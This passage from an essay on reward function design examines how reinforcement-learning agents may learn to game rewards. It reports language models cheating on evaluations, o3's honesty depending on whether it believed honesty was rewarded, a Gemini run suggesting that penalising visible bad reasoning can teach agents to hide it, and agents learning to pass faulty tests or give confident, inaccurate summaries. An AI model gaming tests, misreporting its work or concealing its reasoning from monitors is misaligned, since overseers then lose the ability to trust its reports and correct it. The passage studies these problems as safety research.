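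The arithmetic is right about what the reward function favours, but an agent does not always learn to do that. If developers catch an agent's first few thefts, it may acquire a general aversion to stealing and never learn that careful thefts are rewarded. Byrnes would reply that a capable agent that keeps exploring will find out, and that its aversion will then wear away. The late o3 checkpoint fits his concern well, because its honesty depended heavily on whether it thought the grader was rewarding honesty. However, his argument is mainly about agents that get most of their abilities from reinforcement learning. He accepts that a language model's kindness can be evidence about its character, because the model has learned from people, most of whom are kind.

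Flagrant cheating by language models has also been harder to remove than Byrnes expected. In 2025 he told a reader that o3's dishonesty was a minor fault in its training that companies would soon correct. Højmark and colleagues report that the evaluation organisation METR later detected more cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested in the same way.

One possible remedy is to reward only short-term results, which gives an agent less reason to scheme, but Byrnes thinks this would give up the long-term planning that makes such agents attractive. He would prefer rewards that depend partly on what the agent is thinking, as he believes human compassion does, so that a theft would feel bad even when nobody could detect it. Curiosity rewards already depend on an agent's internal state, since they measure how far an event differs from what the agent predicted.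 But the Gemini run, in which a penalty affected the written reasoning, shows that a reward that responds to signs of bad thoughts may teach an agent to hide those signs.

Byrnes does not claim to have a solution. He has called for a field of "reward function design", because reinforcement learning textbooks have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be and hundreds of pages on how to maximise it. This seems reasonable whichever side is right about the dangers. Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on a network that chooses good rewards, and they leave open how to build one.

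### What a forecast needs

Suppose a company wants to predict what the coding agent will do before using it. Even with the complete reward function, including the faulty test and the reward model's bias toward confidence, the company would need to find out several other things.

- Which environments did the agent train in, and how does the new work differ? If no training task had a faulty test, wanting correct code and wanting to pass tests earned the same reward, and the agent could have learned either. The length of the tasks matters too, because an agent that never had to think beyond the next hour has had less practice at pursuing distant aims.
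- What was the agent like before reinforcement learning began? A language model that already knows about graders can learn to aim at them, and one that has read that cheats are villains may learn more from cheating than the cheat itself.
- In what order did the training happen? Honesty training that comes after months of hacking may teach the agent when to be honest, not to be honest in general. But the effect of order was fairly small in Brown and Young's mazes, so it is better to compare checkpoints than to assume that the earliest lessons or the latest ones dominate.
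- What did the agent actually try? A hack that never occurred in training never earned anything, however highly the reward function would have scored it. Records of the agent's attempts are more informative here than its average score, especially if they show which hacks it tried and whether they paid.
- Does the agent keep learning while it works? If its parameters are frozen, its habits should stay much the same, although notes that it keeps or shares with other agents can still change what it does. If it goes on learning, its customers become part of its training. An agent that arrives with honest habits may then discover that customers prefer confident summaries to accurate ones.
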